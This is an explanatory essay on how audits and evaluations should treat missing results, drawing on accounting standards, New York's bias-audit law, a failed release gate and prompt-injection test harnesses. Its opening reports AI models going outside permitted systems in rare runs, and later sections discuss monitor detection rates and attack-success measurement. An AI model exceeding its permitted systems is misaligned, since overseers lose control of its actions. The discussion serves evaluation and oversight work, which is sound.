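A random audit would probably have missed them as well. With six affected runs among 141,006, a sample of 500 has about a 2% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 55,000 runs. Random audits are good for estimating how common violations are, but finding very rare ones takes a targeted search. Like any other monitor, a targeted search can miss cases. Anthropic's account gives no detection rate for the search, so three incidents is a minimum.

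In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic writes that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It isn't clear whether the audits tested for it. Anthropic has since added direct tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured capture-the-flag task that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. If the earlier audits included no such situation, the lack of a warning was not evidence of how the models would behave in one.

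## How do formal audits and public disclosures treat missing evidence?

Anthropic's statement that its audits gave no warning does not show how thoroughly the auditors had looked. Accountants who check a company's claims must tell readers how much checking they did, because their professional standards allow two kinds of conclusion that need different amounts of work.

### "It is correct" and "we noticed nothing wrong"

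The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards for accountants. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) sets rules for checking claims other than past financial accounts, such as a sustainability report or a statement that a company complies with a law.

For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of approving a materially wrong claim acceptably low, then gives an opinion that the claim is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and concludes only that, based on this work, nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong.

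| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify where a material error is likely | Identify and assess the risks of a material error |
| The company's internal checks | Consider how the company prepared the information | Examine how the checks work and confirm, by more than asking staff, that they are in place |
| Typical evidence | More questions to staff and comparisons of totals; fewer items examined | More testing of internal checks, more outside evidence, more items examined |
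| Conclusion | Nothing suggests a material error | The claim is correct in all material respects |

Suppose an AI developer claims that its agent did something harmful in 1% of 10,000 test runs. For limited assurance, an auditor might ask the engineers how the harness treats crashed runs and compare the 1% with the figures for earlier models. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to check whether the harness treats crashes as the engineers described, and might rescore a sample of runs. If the harness counted crashes as harmless, an auditor giving only limited assurance could easily miss it.

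As with any report without findings, the value of a limited-assurance conclusion depends on the detection rate. Auditors usually can't quantify this rate, which the IAASB accepts. The IAASB also allows limited assurance to range from slightly more than a trivial check to slightly less than reasonable assurance, so two reports with the same conclusion can rest on very different amounts of work. Auditors must therefore summarise their work in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. If they notice a possible material error, they must also keep investigating until they establish whether the error exists.

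Under either kind of assurance, an auditor who can't get enough evidence may not report that they found no problems. IAASB calls this lack of evidence a *scope limitation*. The auditor can give a qualified conclusion, which approves the claim "except for" the affected part, disclaim, which means giving no conclusion, or withdraw from the job where the law allows it. If the developer had lost the logs for one small category of tests, a qualified conclusion might be enough. If it had lost most of its logs, the auditor would have to disclaim or withdraw.

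The auditor must also ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If it won't, the auditor has to reconsider the company's honesty and the reliability of its other evidence. Amendments from IAASB (2026) concern the use of outside experts and apply to work beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

### When the documents for a selected item are missing

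Auditors of financial accounts usually examine a sample of transactions, and sometimes the documents for one of them are missing. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), has two rules for such cases.

The first applies when the auditor is testing a *control*, a procedure meant to prevent errors, such as a manager's approval of every payment. If the auditor can't test a selected payment as planned or by a suitable alternative, they should consider why and should ordinarily count the payment as a deviation from the procedure, which treats absence as a fail.

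In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor can tolerate a deviation rate of 5% and tests 60 items. The auditor may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low if there are no deviations, and too high if there are two or more. Suppose that 58 payments have a manager's approval and the documents for the other two are missing. Excluding those two would leave no deviations in 58, and the control would appear reliable. Under the PCAOB's rule, the two payments count as deviations, so there are two in 60 and the auditor may be unable to rely on the control.

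The company is responsible for keeping the evidence, and if auditors counted missing documents as passes, it could improve its results by losing unfavorable ones. The manager may still have approved both payments, and PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may be a proper one.

The second rule applies when auditors are checking amounts of money. They ask whether their conclusion would change if the items they couldn't examine were wrong. Suppose an auditor examines one invoice in 20, finds errors of $500, and estimates errors of $10,000 in all invoices. The auditor can tolerate at most $50,000. If a sampled invoice for $300 is missing and the whole amount is wrong, the estimate rises by 20 × $300 to $16,000, still well below the limit, so the auditor can leave it. If the missing invoice is for $2,500, the estimate could rise to $60,000, and the auditor should look for other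 evidence about it.

An AI evaluator could use the worst-case failure rate in the same way, to decide which missing results are worth recovering. The PCAOB's rule also requires the auditor to consider whether the reason for the gap suggests fraud or casts doubt on the honesty of the company's managers or employees. A content filter that blocks the most harmful cases is a similar reason to distrust the remaining results, even though it isn't fraud.

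Neither rule helps with transactions that the company never recorded. The PCAOB explains that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, the auditor should start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, someone checking an AI evaluation for silently dropped cases should sample from the list of planned cases instead of the stored results. An amendment to the standard, due in December 2026, changes none of these rules.

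### New York's missing bias audits

An auditor who selects 60 payments knows which documents should exist, and so can identify any that are missing. Outsiders can't do the same for audits required by New York City's Local Law 144, because they can't tell which employers should have one.

The law covers automated tools that screen job applicants or employees seeking promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023.

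The audit compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. For a tool that selects candidates, a group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and still comply.

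For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The study found posted audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have been breaking the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it didn't apply to them.

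*Null Compliance* gives seven possible reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer doesn't use an automated tool.
- It uses one but doesn't know about the law.
- It has decided that its tool isn't covered.
- It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has decided not to publish it.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has posted the documents where they are hard to find.

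An outsider cannot tell the first, which is lawful, from the fifth, which is a breach. The study calls this *null compliance*, meaning that the lack of a posted audit establishes neither compliance nor a breach. The follow-up emails brought in two audits that the search had missed, which is direct evidence for the last reason.

The compliance rate also can't be calculated, because the number of covered employers is unknown. The rate would be 100% if the law covered only the 18 employers that posted an audit, and about 5% if it covered all 391. This differs from the earlier examples, where the evaluator knew the planned population but was missing some results. Even a posted audit doesn't establish that the law applies. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

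#### Are employers hiding bad results?

Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit. The fine for breaking Local Law 144 is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more.

The posted audits in *Null Compliance* are consistent with this, since only nine of their 386 impact ratios are below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also described clients who had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the search began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

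Employers do publish some unfavourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios. The interviews are the most direct evidence that employers withhold audits, but they can't show how often this happens.

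### Applicants whose sex or race is unknown

A published audit can also have missing data, because many applicants don't give their sex or race. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), auditors leave these applicants out of the calculations, and the published summary must include the number of people left out. The department added this requirement to the final rule after public comments.

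In an example in the rule, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), for an impact ratio of 0.84. The calculation leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants the tool rejected, with nothing else changed, the ratio would fall below 0.8. If all 250 were rejected Black applicants, it would be 0.51.

Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits were missing the sex or race of some applicants, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those included. When an audit disclosed how many were left out, they calculated how much each impact ratio could change. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and there are another *x* applicants whose group is unknown. If all *x* belong to this group, its selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).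 Dividing these limits by the known rate of the most-selected group gives the lowest and highest impact ratios.

By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8, including those that already were. The same unknown applicants can't belong to every group at once, and Gerchick and colleagues accept that the assumption is unrealistic. If the unknown applicants have the same mix of sexes and races as the known ones, the figure falls to 28%. Both figures allow for the tool having rejected every unknown applicant in a group, so each is an upper limit under its assumptions.

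Auditors may also leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then justify the exclusion and give the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. The rule is reasonable because ratios for very small groups are unreliable. But auditors used it to omit 20% of the ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, mostly for Indigenous groups. A tool could disadvantage these groups across repeated audits without any published ratio showing it.

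If there is too little real data, an employer can rely on an audit with *test data*, which may be artificial. Gerchick and colleagues found test data in 16% of the audit reports. Some of it was fake applicant scores from a random-number function. If the function generates scores the same way for every group, the impact ratios will tend to be close to 1, however biased the tool is. The law requires the summary to explain how the auditor obtained the test data, but a reader who looks only at the ratios could mistake them for a measurement of the tool.

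The city's rules also let auditors decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). One auditor recorded that tools had "passed" its standards even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor with a gap that large would probably have had to disclaim a conclusion.

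### One problem or at least 17?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed the posted bias audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors identified at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

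Some of the 17 potential violations that the Comptroller's auditors counted may turn out to be lawful. If all 17 are real and include the one the city found, the city detected about 6% of them. At that detection rate, a finding of no problem is almost no evidence that a company complied. The Comptroller blamed the city's procedures. Staff hadn't used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

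The city also relied on complaints to find violations. When the Comptroller's auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's telephone line for residents, 75% of the calls never reached the department. A lack of complaints was therefore weak evidence that employers were complying. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists, and they are less likely to know about it when an employer breaks the law by not notifying them.

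Reviewing posted audits won't reveal employers that should have posted one and didn't, just as sampling recorded sales won't reveal unrecorded ones. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper lists better handling of complaints, written procedures and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. Interviews and demonstrations could help establish whether the law covers an employer, which searching its website can't do.

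### Tests that a developer's report leaves out

Readers of an AI developer's safety report face a problem similar to the one the students in New York had. Suppose a report on a new model doesn't mention a test of whether the model can help with cyberattacks. The developer may not have run the test, or may have considered it irrelevant to a small model. It may also have run the test and withheld the result, either because the result was bad or because publishing the details would help attackers.

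The omission is more informative if the developer had promised to publish the test's results for every model, or had published them for earlier ones. The reader then knows that a result should exist and can ask for it. The reader still can't infer from the omission whether the model is dangerous, so counting the omission as a pass would be a mistake.

An index that ranks developers by transparency has to score the items they don't disclose. If it gives one point for each item disclosed and zero otherwise, it treats absence as a fail. That score is an accurate measure of disclosure, but it doesn't measure conduct. A developer that publishes a test showing serious risks and then releases the model anyway gets the point, while one that runs the same test, fixes the problems and publishes nothing gets zero.

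The objection is right about what the score means, but the score can still be useful. Outsiders have no good reason to give the second developer credit for safety, because they can't check its work, but the zero isn't a good reason to conclude that its model is unsafe.

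## Which reporting rules prevent the error, and what do they cost?

Outsiders can't tell which New York employers should have posted a bias audit, but an evaluator knows which cases it planned and can compare the number of planned cases with the number of results. Jeon describes a release gate (a program that approves or blocks new versions of software) that didn't make this comparison.

### The gate that passed without running its checks

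The software searches stored sensor readings for certain conditions, and the gate tests it on cases with known answers. On one run, the gate finished in 48 seconds and reported a pass. But it had run neither of the two cases meant to confirm that the software raises no false alarms, and only six of the eight cases that check whether results are consistent.

Two rules decided whether the release passed. The first checked for violations only among cases with results, so the part that had run no cases passed. The second combined the consistency cases that ran into a single answer and blocked the release only if that answer was False. Six consistent cases were enough to pass. If none had run, the answer would have been a special value meaning "no answer", which wouldn't have blocked the release either.

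The trouble began with a database that nobody had set up in the test environment. It then passed through five layers, each of which looks reasonable by itself:

1. The environment waited for one database to be ready but not for the other, which answered with a "not found" error.
2. The step that loads the test data turned the error into a warning and carried on.
3. Each affected case recorded an empty result and the status "unavailable".
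4. The gate counted violations only among the cases with results, and never compared the number of those cases with the number planned.
5. The consistency rule accepted "no answer" as the absence of a problem.

The builds stayed green for about two weeks. The only outward sign of the problem was the short running time, which usually looks like good news.

The repaired gate calculates the expected number of cases from the case definitions, so adding a case raises the number. If fewer cases run than expected, the verdict is a third value, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. The consistency rule now blocks a release unless the answer is True, and each part of the gate prints the expected and actual counts. The next build failed with the same six of eight results that had been passing for two weeks. Builds passed again only when the counts reached eight of eight and seven of seven.

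Eleven new tests cover the repaired rule, and six of them fail on the old code because it passes a run without results. Jeon concludes that anyone who builds a gate should test it with an input where every case fails to run, since test cases that all produce results can't reveal this flaw.

The repair ensures that the checks run, but not that the software detects what it should. One detector cleared its threshold by only 0.000177 percentage points, a margin found during separate work on the software. If that detector had stopped working, even the repaired gate would have passed the release.

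The account has a single author, who anonymised the system, so outsiders can't inspect it. The gate tested software that reads sensor data, not an AI model. Jeon describes eight other similar errors but didn't record how many systems turned out to be fine, so the collection can't show how common the problem is. It is also unclear whether other rules in the same gate had the flaw.

### Before and during a run

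Jeon proposes treating a count of zero as evidence only when we know how it arose. The check may have run and found nothing, it may never have run, or no input could have triggered it. An evaluator can rule out the last possibility before spending money on a run.

The corrected harness in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* won't start a prompt injection test if the file or email that should contain the attack text doesn't exist, or if the user's task would never lead the agent to open it. It also won't start if the attacker's goal involves a tool or database column that doesn't exist, or if the agent couldn't complete the user's task in the test environment. The checks on the file or email would have been enough to catch the attack texts that the old harness never delivered.

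A test can also be too small to answer its question. According to the same audit, an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ASR from 60% to 35% requires 62 attack cases per defence. The audit had 43, so its author doesn't take the lack of a clear difference between defences on GPT-5.6 Terra as evidence that the defences have no effect.

The harness should write one record for every planned case during the run, whatever happens to that case. A missing record is then a visible fault, as under NIST's rules for security checklists. The old harness in the audit saved only percentages, and its significance tests relied on counts reconstructed from rounded figures. The corrected harness saves every tool call with its result, each decision by the defence, and the agent's final output. It also marks blocked calls, so a reader can tell an attack that the defence stopped from one that the agent never attempted.

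The list of planned cases has to come from the test plan, not from the cases the software kept. Jeon got this wrong in a program that searches changed files for confidential terms. The program removed deleted files from its list before counting, so it reported checking three of three files when four had changed.

The evaluator should add some known violations, such as transcripts in which an attack clearly succeeded, and investigate if the harness doesn't flag them, because complete records don't show that the harness can detect a violation. An open-source evaluation tool for the website software Drupal has a similar rule for judges. According to Drupal's *Troubleshooting*, the tool doesn't treat a judge as validated unless the judge has scored at least ten items in each of the two human-assigned classes. By default, using an unvalidated judge produces only a warning, but a setting can turn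 a pass that relies on one into a fail.

Ten known violations are a modest test, because a judge that misses one violation in five will still catch all ten about 11% of the time. With 30, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Known violations should not count toward the published rate. They may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones, as the planted omissions in clinical notes were.

### What to print beside a rate

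Reports need to show coverage beside every rate so readers can tell how much of the planned test the rate represents. When results are missing, Drupal's tool prints the number of questions it measured, the total and the number of errors next to the pass rate. Even this total may be too low, because the tool drops badly formed questions when it loads the test file and records them only in a log.

The report should also give the cause of each missing result, since different causes need different fixes. Drupal's tool separately records failed requests, unreadable replies from the judge, replies that aren't numbers, and scores outside the permitted scale. It used to convert a reply such as "ungrounded" into a score of 0, the worst possible, so a badly formatted grade could make the tested system look worse. But if a question lacks the information a grader needs, the tool still leaves that grader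 out of the average without counting an error.

The last figures to add are the lowest and highest possible rates. They take only two divisions to calculate, and they let readers see whether a conclusion depends on the missing cases.

### How other fields mark a real zero

#### An empty list and no list

Security scanners often save their findings in the Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF), a standard from the industry body OASIS. If a scanner runs and finds nothing, the file must contain an empty list of results. If the scanner fails to start or to begin its analysis, the list must be absent or null, a value meaning there is no list.

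Under the standard, an absent list counts as null, so a missing result never becomes an empty list by default. An earlier draft required the file to contain an explicit null after a failure. In *RE*, a message to the standard's mailing list, Golding calls that requirement a bug. Dropping the requirement makes sense, because a scanner that has crashed may be unable to write anything. A correction in OASIS's *Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) also allows a null in place of the file's whole list of scans, to signal that a catastrophic error occurred while software was creating the file.

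An empty list by itself shows that the scanner began its analysis, but not that it covered every file. A scanner that crashes halfway must still provide a list, which is empty if it had found nothing by then. A program that reads the results can also lose the distinction between null and an empty list if it handles them in the same way.

#### Weekly reports of no cases

Health officials face a similar problem when a disease has almost disappeared. *Chapter 18* of a manual from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asks, "How can you tell if zero means zero?"

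During the campaign against polio in the Americas, the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) asked clinics for a weekly report on acute flaccid paralysis, the sudden limb weakness that polio can cause. A clinic without cases had to report that it had none, a practice called *zero reporting*. PAHO could therefore distinguish a missing report from a report of no cases.

PAHO could also check whether clinics were detecting cases of paralysis. Causes other than polio produce about one case of acute flaccid paralysis a year per 100,000 children under 15, so a country with five million children that age should report about 50 cases a year even if it has no polio. If it does, and laboratory tests rule out polio in all of them, polio is probably absent. If it reports only ten, it may have found no polio because clinics are missing cases.

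An AI evaluator could use false alarms in the same way. If a monitor normally flags about 20 in every 1,000 harmless transcripts and then flags none in the next 1,000, it has probably stopped working.

When a case of paralysis didn't get adequate laboratory tests, PAHO classified it as "compatible" with polio. This verdict was inconclusive, and PAHO counted it as a failure by the people doing the surveillance.

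Zero reporting can become a formality. An evaluation in one country suggested that local clinics sent the reports without looking for cases, and that making the reports meaningful would take substantial training. A harness that starts every record at 0 has the same fault, because it will have a record for every planned case even if it examines none. Each record should therefore contain something that only an examination could produce, such as the judge's raw reply.

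### What the rules cost

Counting missing results takes little effort. According to Jeon, a single query, command or comparison would have exposed seven of the nine errors in the collection. Most of the effort goes into dealing with the missing results.

Counting missing results as failures can blame a model for a server fault. Under this rule, the ASB runs in which the server rejected every request would have had an attack success rate of 100%. The rule is fairer when the party being assessed could have prevented the loss, as with a company's missing payment records.

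Excluding missing results lets anyone improve a score by making hard cases drop out. Suppose 20 of 100 attacks would succeed, and the developer sets a time limit that cuts off 15 of those 20 before they finish. If the evaluator excludes the 15, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 20% to 5/85, or 5.9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Reporting 85% coverage gives a careful reader a reason to ask about the time limit, but someone comparing only the rates would still prefer this agent.

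An inconclusive verdict avoids both problems but can stall releases. If each case has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing its result to a random fault, about 63% of 1,000-case runs will lose at least one result, and a gate that requires every result would block those runs. Retrying each lost case once cuts the share of blocked runs to about 0.1%, provided the faults are random.

If a gate often blocks releases for trivial reasons, a team may be tempted to switch it off. The repaired gate in Jeon's account applies the strict rule only to automated builds, so developers can still test offline on their own machines, where some databases may be unavailable.

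An evaluator can also accept some missing results, but has to justify how many. Drupal's tool fails a run if fewer than half of the questions could be scored, however good the scores were. The stated reason is that "A transient judge outage must not read as a PASS on a lucky subset." The threshold protects against a major outage but is too low for most safety claims. If only 100 of 200 attack cases have a verdict and four of those attacks succeeded, the attack success rate is 4% among the measured cases but could be from 2% to 52% among all 200.

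The evaluator can derive a better threshold from the claim. Suppose a developer claims that at most ten of 200 attacks (5%) succeed. If four are known to have succeeded, up to six results can be missing, because the claim would hold even if all six were successes. The evaluator therefore needs results for at least 194 of the 200 attacks, or 97%. In general, with *N* planned cases, *f* observed failures (here, successful attacks) and a maximum failure rate of *L*, the evaluator can accept up to *LN* − *f* missing results.

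This threshold is strict because it is based on the worst possible result for every missing case. To meet it, the evaluator may have to rerun cases or pay people to grade them. A looser threshold can be reasonable if there is good evidence that the losses are random, but the evaluator should set it before the run, because afterwards it is too easy to choose one that the results meet.

Keeping records of clean cases also has drawbacks. US health authorities used to track suspected measles cases that turned out to be something else, as evidence that doctors were looking for the disease. They stopped in 2006, after the country eliminated local transmission. CDC says the data were hard to collect in some areas and required a lot of information about people who didn't have measles. There was also no standard for how many suspected cases to expect. Saving the transcript of every AI test case is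 much easier, though transcripts may contain personal data or working attack texts that the evaluator can't publish.

### A model results table

The table below applies these rules to an invented test of an agent whose developer claims that at most 5% of attacks succeed. The evaluator planned 200 attacks by each of three routes. The harness also received 20 known successful attacks per route, which don't count toward the rates. Before the run, the evaluator decided that a route passes if its highest possible ASR is at most 5%, fails if its lowest possible ASR is above 5%, and is otherwise inconclusive.

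| Route | Cases with a verdict | Successful attacks | ASR in measured cases | Lowest and highest possible ASR | Causes of missing results | Known successes caught | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 198 of 200 (99%) | 4 | 2.0% | 2.0% to 3.0% | 2 server errors | 20 of 20 | Pass |
| Files | 170 of 200 (85%) | 3 | 1.8% | 1.5% to 16.5% | 24 judge refusals, 6 parse failures | 12 of 20 (judge refused 8) | Inconclusive |
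| Web pages | 196 of 200 (98%) | 14 | 7.1% | 7.0% to 9.0% | 4 crashes | 20 of 20 | Fail |
| All routes | 564 of 600 (94%) | 21 | 3.7% | 3.5% to 9.5% | 36 missing results | 52 of 60 | Inconclusive |

Reporting only the overall ASR of 3.7% would make the developer's claim look true. The separate rows show that attacks through web pages succeed too often. Files have the lowest measured ASR, but also by far the most missing results.

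The judge refused to grade 40% of the known successes in files, compared with 12% of the ordinary cases, so successful attacks are probably more common among the refused cases than the graded ones. If the judge refuses real successes at the same rate as known ones, the three it graded suggest about two more among the refusals. An estimate based on three cases is too weak to justify a pass, so the evaluator should have people or another judge grade the 30 missing cases. The route passes if at most seven of them are successful attacks.

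The pass for email applies only to the 200 planned attacks. To make a claim about similar attacks in general, the evaluator would also need a confidence interval. For the 198 measured email cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 5%, so its upper end is right at the developer's limit.
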